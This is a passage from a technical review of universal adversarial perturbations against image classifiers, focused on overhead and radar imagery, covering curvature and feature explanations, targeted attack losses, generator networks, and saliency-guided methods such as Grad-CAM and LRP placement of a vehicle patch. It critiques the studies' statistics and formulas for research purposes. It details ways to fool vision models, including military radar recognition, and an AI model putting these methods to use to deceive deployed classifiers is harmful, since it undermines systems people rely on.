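Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the decision boundary's second derivatives over 100 images for LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, and kept the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. This was comparable to their original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars had a lower success rate. The original algorithm's perturbations also pointed along highly curved directions, although that algorithm does not search for curvature.

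This is good evidence that shared curvature and universal perturbations occur together, but the 85% result comes from one small network and tiny photographs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier on an image depends on the image's distance to the boundary, and that a curved boundary isn't necessarily closer than a flat one. The link with curvature is a correlation observed in neural networks.

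### The perturbation as a feature

The other explanation is that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, which outweigh those in the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by giving a VGG19 network three inputs: an image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum. They recorded the scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each input, then measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for the image and with those for the perturbation.

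When a targeted universal perturbation was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the correlation was also higher with the perturbation, but the difference was smaller. With a perturbation computed for a single image, the correlation was higher with the image, even though the network mislabeled the sum. To check the measure, the researchers added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. The network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of those, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's.

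Zhang and colleagues conclude that the images behave like noise to the perturbation. If so, an attacker should be able to compute $v$ using unrelated images as the background. They tried three other photograph collections and obtained almost the same success rates as with ImageNet. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background does matter in some way, perhaps because $v$ has to override the kinds of structure that real scenes contain.

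Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined what these features look like in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They computed targeted patterns for ten broad ImageNet classes by mini-batch gradient descent and cut random 80 by 80 pixel patches from them. The patches that were most effective on their own tended to be those a person could recognize as the target, such as a bird or a cat's head. The patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted, whereas per-image perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels. This tolerance could be useful for overhead tiles, where the position of objects is often arbitrary.

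These features are much poorer than real ones. Park and colleagues added perturbations to images and labeled each image with the perturbation's target class, so the perturbation was the only clue to the label. They then trained new networks on these images. Networks trained on per-image perturbations reached up to 74.5% accuracy on normal test images, but those trained on universal perturbations reached at most 23.2%.

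The two accounts are compatible. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, computed the curved directions for one class at a time. Moving along a direction in which the boundary bends around the images pushed nearly any image into that class. Directions with the opposite curvature pushed images out of it, and flat directions had little effect. Adding a faint diamond stripe to a CIFAR-10 deer, for example, turned its label into "frog". They found that the score of class $c$ splits approximately into two parts:

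$$F_c(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_\perp)$$

Here $x_d$ is the amount of the direction $d$ in the image and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image. Adding more of $d$ changes only $G$, so it affects the score in much the same way whatever $x_\perp$ is. A direction like this is both a shared curved direction and a feature. Jetley and colleagues also found that networks use these directions to classify clean images, so suppressing them reduces accuracy.

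All these experiments used ordinary photographs. The closest counterpart for overhead images is the entropy measurement by Sun and colleagues, which included one EuroSAT network and favors the feature account.

### Sending every tile to one class

*Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing*, by Bai, Wang and Wen, applies the mini-batch method to overhead tiles. To send every tile to class $t$, it minimizes

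$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[J(\theta, x + v, t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty \le 15$$

where $J$ is ordinary cross-entropy. The pattern starts as random noise, and 500 iterations of gradient descent with momentum then adjust it. The budget of 15 is half as large again as the 10 that Wang and colleagues allowed.

Bai, Wang and Wen computed a separate pattern for each of EuroSAT's ten classes, as the target, on each of four networks. They compared these 40 patterns with four per-image attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version, projected gradient descent (PGD), and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also tries to keep the perturbation small. The table gives the lowest and highest share of test tiles classified as the target class across the ten targets.

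| Network | FGSM (one step) | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0–99.85% | 76.85–100% | 16.94–51.81% | 82.11–100% | 97.54–100% |
| DenseNet121 | 0–99.93% | 95.93–100% | 34.69–80.94% | 96.07–100% | 100% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 0–66.76% | 84.93–100% | 11.43–69.63% | 95.85–100% | 99.98–100% |
| ResNet18 | 0–93.74% | 96.65–100% | 20.48–61.31% | 98.85–100% | 99.69–100% |

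The universal patterns clearly work on the networks for which Bai, Wang and Wen computed them, but the table doesn't show that they are stronger than per-image attacks, because the iterative per-image attacks ran for only five iterations. For one target class on AlexNet, PGD made the network classify 82.11% of tiles as the target class, compared with 99.52% for the universal pattern. The best per-image perturbations at the same budget would do at least as well as any universal pattern, so this gap shows only that five iterations were too few. The results more fairly suggest that 500 iterations in advance achieve roughly the success of five iterations on every image, with no further computation for each new image.

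FGSM is a poor baseline here. Its success rate was 0.00% in 22 of the 40 cases, although about a tenth of the tiles belong to the target class before any attack, so the attack must have moved even those tiles into other classes. When the target was class 7, however, the rate was over 93% on three of the networks. A single step of size 15 may have sent nearly every tile to class 7, whichever class was the target.

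The success rate also counts tiles that already belong to $t$, but this hardly matters when the rate is this high. If a tenth of the tiles belong to $t$ and all of them keep their label, the lowest universal result, 97.54%, becomes (97.54 − 10) / 90, or 97.3%, for the remaining tiles. The same correction would lower a reported 20% to 11%.

The larger budget is probably one reason these rates are so much higher than the "sea lion" results on ImageNet, but Bai, Wang and Wen tested only one budget, so their results can't confirm this.

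### Changing one class and sparing the rest

For the narrower attack, which should relabel only one source class, Bai, Wang and Wen add a second term to the loss:

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\left[J(\theta, x_s + v, t)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_o}\left[J(\theta, x_o + v, C(x_o))\right]$$

The perturbation should move the source-class images $x_s$ to $t$ and leave every other image $x_o$ with the label $C(x_o)$ that the network gave it when clean. The attack uses the network's labels because no network classifies every image correctly. The two terms have equal weight ($\alpha = 1$).

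They drew ten random pairs of source and target class for each of three datasets and attacked the same four networks. They report the share of source images that the network assigns to $t$ and the share of all other images that it assigns to $t$. The second share should be low, but it can't be zero because the "other" images include the target class. The last column of the table shows the rate that perfect labeling would produce, given the class sizes.

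| Dataset | Source images sent to $t$ | Other images labeled $t$ | Other images that belong to $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 83.83–100% | 11.00–12.73% | about 8–12.5% |
| AID | 67.20–100% | 2.56–4.74% | about 2.2–4.4% |
| UC Merced | 42.00–100% | 6.10–16.30% | 5% |

On EuroSAT, the rate would be 11.1% with nine equal classes. The actual classes contain 2,000 to 3,000 images each, so the rate can reach 12.5% for a large target class. A reported rate near 12% may therefore reflect almost no side effect, although it looks like a side effect on one tile in eight. The AID results are similar.

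The published percentages for UC Merced are consistent with a test set of 50 images per class. That leaves 1,000 images outside the source class, 50 of which belong to the target class. In the worst case, on AlexNet, the network labeled 163 of these 1,000 images as the target, so at least 113 of those labels were wrong. The same perturbation moved only 26 of the 50 source images to the target class, less than a quarter as many.

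Bai, Wang and Wen suggest that some images are robust. The small dataset may be another reason, since half of UC Merced provides only 50 images per class for computing the pattern.

The "other" rate also misses some errors, because it counts only images that the network classifies as $t$. If the target is forest and the perturbation makes the network classify a river as a highway, the rate doesn't include that error. The second loss term should discourage such errors, but the paper doesn't report the networks' accuracy on the other classes, which would directly measure whether the attack is discreet.

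The most informative experiment removes the protecting term by setting $\alpha = 0$. On EuroSAT, this raised the share of images from other classes labeled $t$ from 11.00–12.73% to between 59.75% and 100%, even though the attacker had optimized the pattern on images of a single class. We would expect this if the pattern contains strong features of the target class, and it is some of the best evidence for the feature account on overhead images. It also shows that the term is necessary, but results for only two values of $\alpha$ cannot show whether a weight between 0 and 1, or above 1, would give a better balance.

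Bai, Wang and Wen computed every pattern from the gradients of the network they then tested it on, although they describe their method as applicable to black-box attacks. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they focused mainly on white-box settings and did not study transfer, so these success rates may not hold for an attacker without access to the victim model.

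## Producing the perturbation with an encoder-decoder network

The algorithms described so far adjust the pixel values of the perturbation $v$ directly. An attacker can instead train a second neural network, a generator, to output $v$. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a pattern the size of an image:

$$v = G_{\theta_1}(z)$$

Here $\theta_1$ denotes the generator's weights, the only values that training changes. The attacker still needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $v$, but uses it to adjust $\theta_1$ instead of $v$. After training, the attacker runs the generator once, saves the output and adds it to images like any other universal perturbation.

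A generator changes the search because each of its weights affects many pixels. As a minimal example, suppose that two pixel values always equal the same weight $w$, and that the gradient of the loss is 3 for one value and −1 for the other. Direct optimization would raise one value and lower the other. The generator can only change $w$, whose gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so both values rise. In general, if $g$ is the gradient with respect to $v$, a small step of size $\eta$ on the weights changes the pattern by about

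$$\Delta v \approx \eta\, J J^\top g$$

where direct optimization would change it by $\eta g$. The matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every pixel value with respect to every weight. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so a convolutional generator tends to favor patterns that repeat across the frame.

*Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) describes a per-image attack that trains an encoder-decoder network to rebuild one image from white noise while fooling the classifier. The attack relies on an earlier finding that the architecture of such a network already captures many of the statistics of natural images. A generator might therefore steer $v$ toward the kinds of texture that classifiers respond to, which might help the attacker.

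Direct optimization could find any pattern that a generator can output, so a generator can't raise the best possible success rate. It can only make a good pattern easier to find, or steer the search toward patterns that work better on new images.

### The early generators

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, called their generator a universal adversarial network. It has no encoder. Five deconvolution layers, which enlarge their input, turn 100 random numbers into a small three-channel map, and three fully connected layers turn the map into the perturbation. The generator has far more weights than the perturbation has pixel values, since for a 224 by 224 color photograph, the last layer alone uses 1,024 × 150,528 weights, or about 154 million, to set 150,528 values.

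Hayes and Danezis started with a faint pattern, a tenth of the permitted size, and strengthened it whenever the loss stopped improving. For an image that the classifier assigns to class $k$ when clean, the generator minimizes

$$\max\left\{\log p_k(x+v) - \max_{j \neq k} \log p_j(x+v),\; 0\right\} + \alpha \|v\|_p$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$. The left-hand term falls to zero once another class overtakes $k$, so images that already fool the classifier stop contributing. The other term penalizes large patterns.

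This procedure resembles training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the victim classifier replaces the discriminator, but its weights stay fixed.

Hayes and Danezis report mixed results, although they write that their generator consistently outperforms the accumulation algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. With a budget of 10, the generator's error rates on unseen images were 7.1 to 9.4 percentage points higher than accumulation's for three CIFAR-10 networks, but only 0.2 to 3.3 points higher for three ImageNet networks. With a limit on the L2 norm instead, the generator did worse than accumulation on four of the six networks.

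The error rates differed by at most one point whether the generator always received the same $z$ or received new random numbers throughout training. Varying the noise therefore made little difference for an attacker who needs only one pattern, but it lets the generator output many different patterns, which could be useful against a defender who has learned to recognize one of them.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, used a full encoder-decoder network. The network's input is a fixed random pattern the same size as the image. They tried a U-Net, whose skip connections carry information from the encoder straight to the decoder, and a ResNet generator, which shrinks its input, processes it in several residual blocks and enlarges it again. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments. Adding a discriminator loss made the results worse,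 which makes sense because the perturbation doesn't have to look like a photograph.

Under an L2 limit of 2,000, using an encoder-decoder network instead of accumulation raised the share of changed labels from 84.5% to 94.9% on VGG19 but lowered it from 88.5% to 79.5% on ResNet152.

### Shifting pixels as well as changing their values

The direct predecessor of the remote sensing method comes from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*. Their generator has one encoder and two decoders. One decoder outputs the usual additive pattern $v$, and the other outputs a flow field $f$, which gives every pixel position a small horizontal and vertical displacement. The adversarial image is

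$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{F}_f(x) + v$$

where $\mathcal{F}_f(x)$ is the image after the displacements. Each new pixel takes its value from the displaced position in the original image. That position usually falls between pixels, so the method takes a weighted average of the four around it.

Suppose a pixel with value 50 has a neighbor with value 150. A displacement of a tenth of a pixel toward the neighbor gives 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 60, a change of 10 levels. On a uniform surface, the same displacement changes nothing. The same flow field therefore produces different pixel changes in each image, and these concentrate at edges. Where the contrast is high, they can exceed the budget for $v$.

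A separate parameter, $\tau$, limits how much the displacements of neighboring pixels can differ. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues set it to 0.1 because larger values visibly distorted some photographs, especially where straight lines became curved. That could be a particular problem for overhead tiles, which often show runways, roofs and parking bays. Wang and colleagues criticize the visual quality of earlier universal methods on remote sensing images.

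To make the additive pattern fit the budget, the method divides the decoder's output by its largest absolute value and multiplies it by $\epsilon$. The generator then minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(\ell_i + 1)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy for image $i$. The minus sign means that training raises the cross-entropy. The logarithm stops a few badly misclassified images from dominating. Its derivative is $1/(\ell_i + 1)$, so an image with a cross-entropy of 9 has a tenth of the influence it would otherwise have. Shafahi and colleagues used a cap on the loss for the same purpose.

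The additive pattern causes most of the misclassifications. With $\epsilon = 0.04$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 gray levels, the pattern alone fooled four ImageNet networks on 90.60% to 97.06% of photographs. Adding the flow field at the same $\epsilon$ raised these rates by 1.4 to 7.2 points, but it also allowed changes beyond the additive limit.

### The training stage for overhead images

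Wang and colleagues keep the additive pattern and leave out the flow field. They train a generator first and later adjust its output with saliency maps. The training stage works as follows:

1. Draw random noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Pass it through the generator. Convolution and pooling layers shrink it to small maps, and upsampling layers enlarge these to the size of an image.
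3. Limit every value of the output to the range from −10 to 10.
4. Add this pattern to each training image and clip the result to valid pixel values.
5. Give the perturbed images to the classifier and compute the cross-entropy between its predictions and the correct labels.
6. Update the generator's weights and leave the classifier unchanged.

Wang and colleagues cite SegNet, an encoder-decoder network for segmenting images, for the generator's design. In segmentation, the encoder condenses a photograph and the decoder uses the condensed version to label each pixel. The generator's input is random noise, which has no content to condense, so the encoder's purpose is less clear. It may give the perturbation structure at several scales. For example, four pooling layers that each halve the width and height would shrink a 256 by 256 input to 16 by 16, and each position in the smallest map would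 influence a block of at least 16 by 16 pixels in the output.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate perturbation for each of four PatternNet classifiers: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet34 and ResNet101. They trained on 50 random images from each of the 38 classes and validated on 9,158 images. They set both the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, to 0.001.

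They ran 50 iterations but did not define the term. An iteration is more likely a full pass over the 1,900 training images than a single update, because 50 updates would be very few for a network starting from random weights. Fifty full passes would mean 95,000 perturbed images, a normal amount for this kind of training.

The paper also does not specify whether $z$ stays fixed or how the generator's output is kept within the budget. The results of Hayes and Danezis suggest that fixing $z$ matters little, but the method of limiting the output could matter more. Rescaling the output to between −10 and 10, as in the method of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, preserves the relative sizes of the values, whereas clipping sets every value beyond that range to −10 or 10. Before the saliency adjustment, the patterns' average L2 norms ranged from 3,665 to 4,159, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of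 8.3 to 9.4 levels per pixel value.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training for VGG16 with the training images in four different random orders and obtained four visibly different patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found the same with accumulation and measured how far apart the patterns were, whereas Wang and colleagues only show pictures of theirs. The image order may not be the only cause, since a new run could also start from different generator weights and noise. It would be useful to know how much the success rate varies between such runs, because competing methods often differ by only a point or two.

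### The sign of the objective

In lightly tidied notation, Wang and colleagues print their training objective as

$$\min_{\theta_1} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(C_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

with ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the images, as the loss $L$. This loss is low when the classifier is right. A probability of 0.95 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A generator that minimized this loss would produce a pattern that helps the classifier.

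The inner maximum doesn't solve the problem because it picks the most harmful $\delta$ for each image separately. As a result, $\delta$ is neither universal nor an output of the generator, and $\theta_1$ no longer appears in the expression being minimized. Minimizing a maximum suits a defender, who adjusts the classifier's weights to keep the worst-case loss low.

A form that matches the procedure is

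$$\max_{\theta_1} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\left(C_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x_i + v)),\, y_i\right) \quad \text{with} \quad v = G_{\theta_1}(z), \;\; \|v\|_\infty \le 10$$

Most training software minimizes, so in practice the generator would minimize $-L$. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of maximization for direct optimization, and Poursaeed and colleagues state that the generator's loss must fall as the cross-entropy rises. The mistake in Wang and colleagues' paper is probably only in the formula. Their code almost certainly trained the generator to raise the cross-entropy, since a generator trained to lower it would not have fooled the classifiers on more than 94% of images.

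### What the generator contributes

Wang and colleagues argue that an encoder-decoder network learns the distribution of perturbations better and generates them more efficiently. They give no training times to support the efficiency claim. Each training step should take more computation than a step of direct optimization, because the gradient has to pass through a second network. A trained generator can produce further patterns quickly, but a universal attack needs only one pattern.

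Their comparisons don't isolate the generator's effect on the success rate either. They compare their method with accumulation and with the method of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, which also uses a generator, but not with mini-batch gradient ascent on the pixel values of $v$. Shafahi and colleagues found that this simple method did much better than accumulation on ImageNet, so an advantage over accumulation could come from the gradient training alone.

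Weng, Luo and colleagues come closer to the right experiment, though for ordinary photographs, in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. They trained both kinds of attack with the same six losses and a perturbation budget of 10, using five passes over 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of labels changed when the attacker has full access to the network, averaged over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

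| What the loss does | Direct optimization | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the cross-entropy for the clean label | 94.21% | 98.95% |
| Raises a cross-entropy based on the change in scores | 94.20% | 98.49% |
| Pushes another class's score above that of the original class | 88.25% | 97.91% |
| Makes the scores less similar to the clean scores | 96.11% | 95.59% |
| Increases activity in the hidden layers | 89.97% | 92.18% |
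| Favors the class that was least likely before the attack | 87.93% | 87.77% |

Weng and colleagues' generator takes the image as input and produces a different perturbation for each one. They call it universal because the same trained generator works for any image, but it has much more freedom than a single fixed pattern. The generator appears to have an advantage with four of the losses, including the cross-entropy that Wang and colleagues use, but the 4.7-point gap for cross-entropy may come entirely from that freedom. The results with two other losses are more informative, because direct optimization did as well or slightly better even though it was restricted to one pattern.

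Direct optimization also did better in their targeted attacks. It caused 76.59% to 78.09% of photographs to be classified as the target class, depending on the loss, compared with 69.00% to 71.92% for the generator. These figures are averages over eight target classes and the same three networks. Weng and colleagues conclude that the two approaches don't differ significantly in how often they fool the classifier.

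Results from separate papers allow a rougher comparison that includes generators with a single fixed output. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list published results for ImageNet networks with a budget of 10, including those for the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues and for NAG, a generator from the same period whose training also rewards variety among its patterns. The table adds the additive-only results of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, who also used 10,000 training photographs and 50,000 test photographs. The last column covers five direct methods that use mini-batches.

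| Network | Poursaeed and colleagues | NAG | Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, additive only | Direct methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83.70% | 77.57% | 97.06% | 94.30–98.43% |
| VGG19 | 80.10% | 83.78% | 94.80% | 94.98–97.81% |
| ResNet152 | not given | 87.24% | 95.15% | 90.08–92.90% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.70% | 90.37% | 90.60% | 88.94–93.28% |

On VGG16, the best and worst generators are almost 20 points apart, while the best generator falls within the range of the direct methods. The loss and other training details therefore seem to matter more than the choice between a generator and direct optimization. Small differences in the table mean little because the papers used different losses and training lengths.

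Direct methods have also continued to improve. The method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025 has the highest figures in the last column for all four networks. For each batch, it slightly adjusts a copy of the classifier's weights, and then the images, to make the classifier more accurate on them. It then updates $v$ against the adjusted weights and images, which are harder to attack. With only 500 training photographs, the share of labels it changed was on average 12.1 points higher than with the best earlier method.

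Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) still favor generators. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, they attacked models that match images with captions. In a preliminary test, they found that the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues did better than accumulation, even when projected gradient descent replaced DeepFool, and they credited its ability to model distributions. In their main experiment, however, a method without a generator beat the same generator by 3 to 19 points on five of six models when the task was to find the right caption and the attacker had full access to the model. That method also used its own form of data augmentation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect either.

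Researchers could settle the question for overhead images by repeating the training stage of Wang and colleagues with an array of 196,608 directly optimized values in place of $G_{\theta_1}(z)$. They would keep the loss, budget, images and number of passes the same and tune the learning rate separately for each method. Before the saliency adjustment, the generator's patterns already fooled the four classifiers on 94.41% to 97.02% of the validation images, so direct optimization could improve on them by at most 3 to 6 points. With 9,158 images, the standard error at these success rates is about 0.2 points, but differences between training runs could be larger, so each method would need several runs.

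## Using saliency maps to find the sensitive regions

Wang and colleagues describe their method as an encoder-decoder network combined with an "attention mechanism". Attention here means a saliency map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's decision. It is unrelated to the attention layers in a transformer. They aim to make the perturbation strong in the regions that matter most to the classifier and weak elsewhere, so that a smaller total change fools it just as often.

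### How Grad-CAM works

One of the best-known ways to make a saliency map comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on any convolutional network and needs no retraining. The method starts from the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each responding to some feature, such as a part of an object. These maps still record where a feature occurs, and the fully connected layers after them lose that information. For a class $c$ with score $s_c$, Grad-CAM calculates

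$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. The left-hand formula averages the gradient over all positions, which gives one weight for how much feature $k$ raises the score of class $c$. The right-hand formula adds up the maps using these weights. The ReLU function then sets negative totals to zero, because regions with negative totals probably belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left the ReLU out, the maps located the class less well.

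Suppose the layer outputs two maps of 2 by 2 positions. The first has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is 0.5. The second has a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left corner, −2 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere. The ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so only the top left corner remains salient.

The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 positions for the VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image. To test how well the maps locate objects in ImageNet photographs, the team kept only the values above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The error rate for VGG-16 was 56.51%, which includes the 30.38% of photographs that the network misclassified. The box was therefore wrong for about 38% of the photographs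 that the network classified correctly.

Some saliency methods produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested for this by randomizing the network's weights and, separately, the labels of its training data. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both cases. Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that shows finer detail, failed, so an attacker who wants more precise maps can't rely on it.

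### Why overhead scenes are harder to map

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined how saliency methods work on overhead images in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. They studied networks that can give one image several labels, but most of the problems they found should also affect single-label classifiers. In one scene they cite, Grad-CAM located only one of five airplanes. They attribute this to the averaging step, which merges the gradients from separate objects into a single weight per feature map, so the object with the largest gradient dominates.

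Tiles of uniform land cover cause a different problem, because they have no small region that an attacker could usefully single out. Unlike a photograph of a dog, a tile of farmland has no background. In one example, Klotz and colleagues removed pixels from a tile in order of their Grad-CAM importance. The network still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.98 with 10% of the pixels removed and 0.64 with half removed. In another example, a black rectangle over part of a field raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.99.

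An attacker needs to know where a change would do the most damage, and even an accurate saliency map doesn't measure exactly that. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a black pixel contributes nothing to the score, but changing it affects the score strongly if its weight is large. Grad-CAM likewise shows which regions support a label. These often overlap with the most sensitive regions, but a universal perturbation that works by adding strong features of another class could add them to an empty part of the scene.

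### Adjusting the finished perturbation

Wang and colleagues adjust the generator's pattern in a modifying stage with five steps:

1. Make a saliency map for each training image.
2. Binarize the map, so that salient pixels become 1 and all others 0.
3. Add up the binary maps of all the training images. The total $y_{ij}$ is the number of images in which position $(i, j)$ was salient.
4. Choose a threshold $T$ to divide the positions into two groups.
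5. Strengthen the perturbation where the total is above the threshold and weaken it everywhere else:

$$v'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, v_{ij} & \text{if } y_{ij} > T \\ \beta\, v_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \alpha > 1 \text{ and } 0 < \beta < 1$$

Take a perturbation with only four entries, arranged 2 by 2 and all of size 10. Its L2 norm is 20. Suppose that the summed maps are 3, 1, 2 and 0 at these positions, and that $T = 1.5$, $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The entries with totals of 3 and 2 grow to 12, and the other two shrink to 5. The new norm is

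$$\sqrt{12^2 + 5^2 + 12^2 + 5^2} = \sqrt{338} \approx 18.4$$

The perturbation is now 8% smaller by this measure, but two of its entries exceed the budget of 10. Clipping them to 10 would reduce the norm to 15.8, and the step would then only have weakened half of the pattern.

The paper gives no values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $T$ and doesn't mention clipping the pattern again after this step. The generator's patterns already used most of the budget, so an $\alpha$ above about 1.2 would push a typical value past 10 on all four networks. If Wang and colleagues didn't clip again, the adjusted patterns had a larger budget than the competing methods. If they did, they could strengthen the pattern only slightly in the salient regions.

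Summing the maps also discards most of their information about individual images, leaving only which parts of the frame tend to be salient. This approach suits PatternNet, whose objects are tightly framed, and the sum probably peaks near the center. In other datasets, objects can appear anywhere. If each of the 1,900 maps marked a quarter of the frame at random, every position would have an expected total of 475 with a standard deviation of about 19, and a threshold near 475 would split the frame almost entirely by chance.

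Per-image attacks don't have this limitation. *CAMERAS* (2021) used its own high-resolution saliency maps to guide projected gradient descent on ImageNet photographs, letting the perturbation grow freely in each photograph's salient regions and restricting it elsewhere. This reduced the perturbation's norm by 56.5% on average, while a ResNet-50 remained 99.99% confident in its wrong labels. The reduction came partly from removing the limit on individual pixels in the salient regions, so it doesn't show how much saliency would help under a fixed budget.

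### What the adjustment achieved

Wang and colleagues tested each perturbation with and without the modifying stage. The table shows results from an early version of their paper, with changes in success rate converted to numbers of images out of the 9,158 used for validation.

| Network | ASR without | ASR with | Extra images fooled | L2 norm without | L2 norm with | Change in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
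| VGG16 | 95.72% | 95.77% | 5 | 3,976 | 3,956 | −0.5% |
| VGG19 | 94.41% | 94.74% | 30 | 3,984 | 3,970 | −0.4% |
| ResNet34 | 95.82% | 95.96% | 13 | 3,493 | 3,433 | −1.7% |
| ResNet101 | 97.02% | 97.09% | 6 | 4,077 | 3,882 | −4.8% |

The revised paper reports a much larger reduction on VGG16, where the magnitude falls by 16% and the success rate rises by 0.03 percentage points, or about three images. Before the adjustment, the success rates range from 94.41% to 97.02% in both versions, but the magnitudes range from 3,493 to 4,077 in the early version and from 3,665 to 4,159 in the revised one. A new set of perturbations would normally change both the success rates and the magnitudes, so it is hard to know which magnitudes to trust.

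The results for ResNet34 also differ between tables in the early version of the paper. The comparison with other methods lists a success rate of 96.26% and a magnitude of 3,628 for the finished perturbation, while the test of the modifying stage lists 95.96% and 3,433. If the first pair is correct, the modifying stage made the perturbation 3.9% larger than the unadjusted one. Wang and colleagues call this stage unstable.

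The gains in success rate are too small to show that the saliency maps help. Gains of 3 to 13 images out of 9,158 could easily be chance. The gain of 30 images on VGG19 is less likely to be chance, because it would be statistically significant unless the adjustment changed the outcome for more than about 230 images in total. But even a real gain could come from values that exceed the budget.

The reduction in magnitude is larger in the revised paper, but achieving it may not require saliency maps either. Reducing every value by 16% would be the same as lowering the budget from 10 to 8.4. A perturbation that already fools the network on about 95% of images might lose very little effectiveness from that reduction. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their adjustment with this simple alternative.

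A better test would compare four versions of the same perturbation, all with the same L2 norm and clipped to the same budget. The first would follow the summed saliency map, the second would follow a randomly shifted copy of the map, the third would reverse the map so that the perturbation was weaker in salient regions, and the fourth would shrink every value equally. If the maps identify sensitive regions, the first version should fool the network most often and the third least often. At a lower budget, perhaps 4 or 5, the success rates would be further from 100% and any differences would be easier to see.

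### A patch that follows the vehicle

Radar images of vehicles seem better suited to this idea, because each contains one small target on a mostly uniform background. In *ULAN* (*Remote Sensing*, 2022), Du, Bi and colleagues attacked only the area around the target. They used MSTAR, a US military research collection of radar images of ten types of vehicle.

Their saliency maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced to divide a classifier's decision among the pixels. It starts with the score of one class and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ shares its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

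$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the output of neuron $i$ multiplied by the weight of its connection to $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to $j$. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received inputs of 3 and 1, it passes back 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays approximately constant from layer to layer, so the pixel values of the map add up to roughly the class score. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, this map has the full resolution of the image.

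The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. A U-Net generator turns random noise into a patch of 44 by 44 pixels.
2. Layer-wise relevance propagation makes a heatmap of the radar image, using a surrogate VGG16 network.
3. The method blurs and binarizes the heatmap and finds its centroid, the average position of the salient pixels.
4. It adds the patch to the image at the centroid, after a random shift of up to five pixels in each direction, and clips the result to valid pixel values.
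5. During training, the generator's weights change to fool the victim model while keeping the L2 norm of the patch small.

The patch is universal, but its position depends on the image, so an attacker has to make a heatmap of every new image to place it. Each heatmap takes a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate. Training the patch also uses the victim's gradients, so the attack is white-box until the patch is finished.

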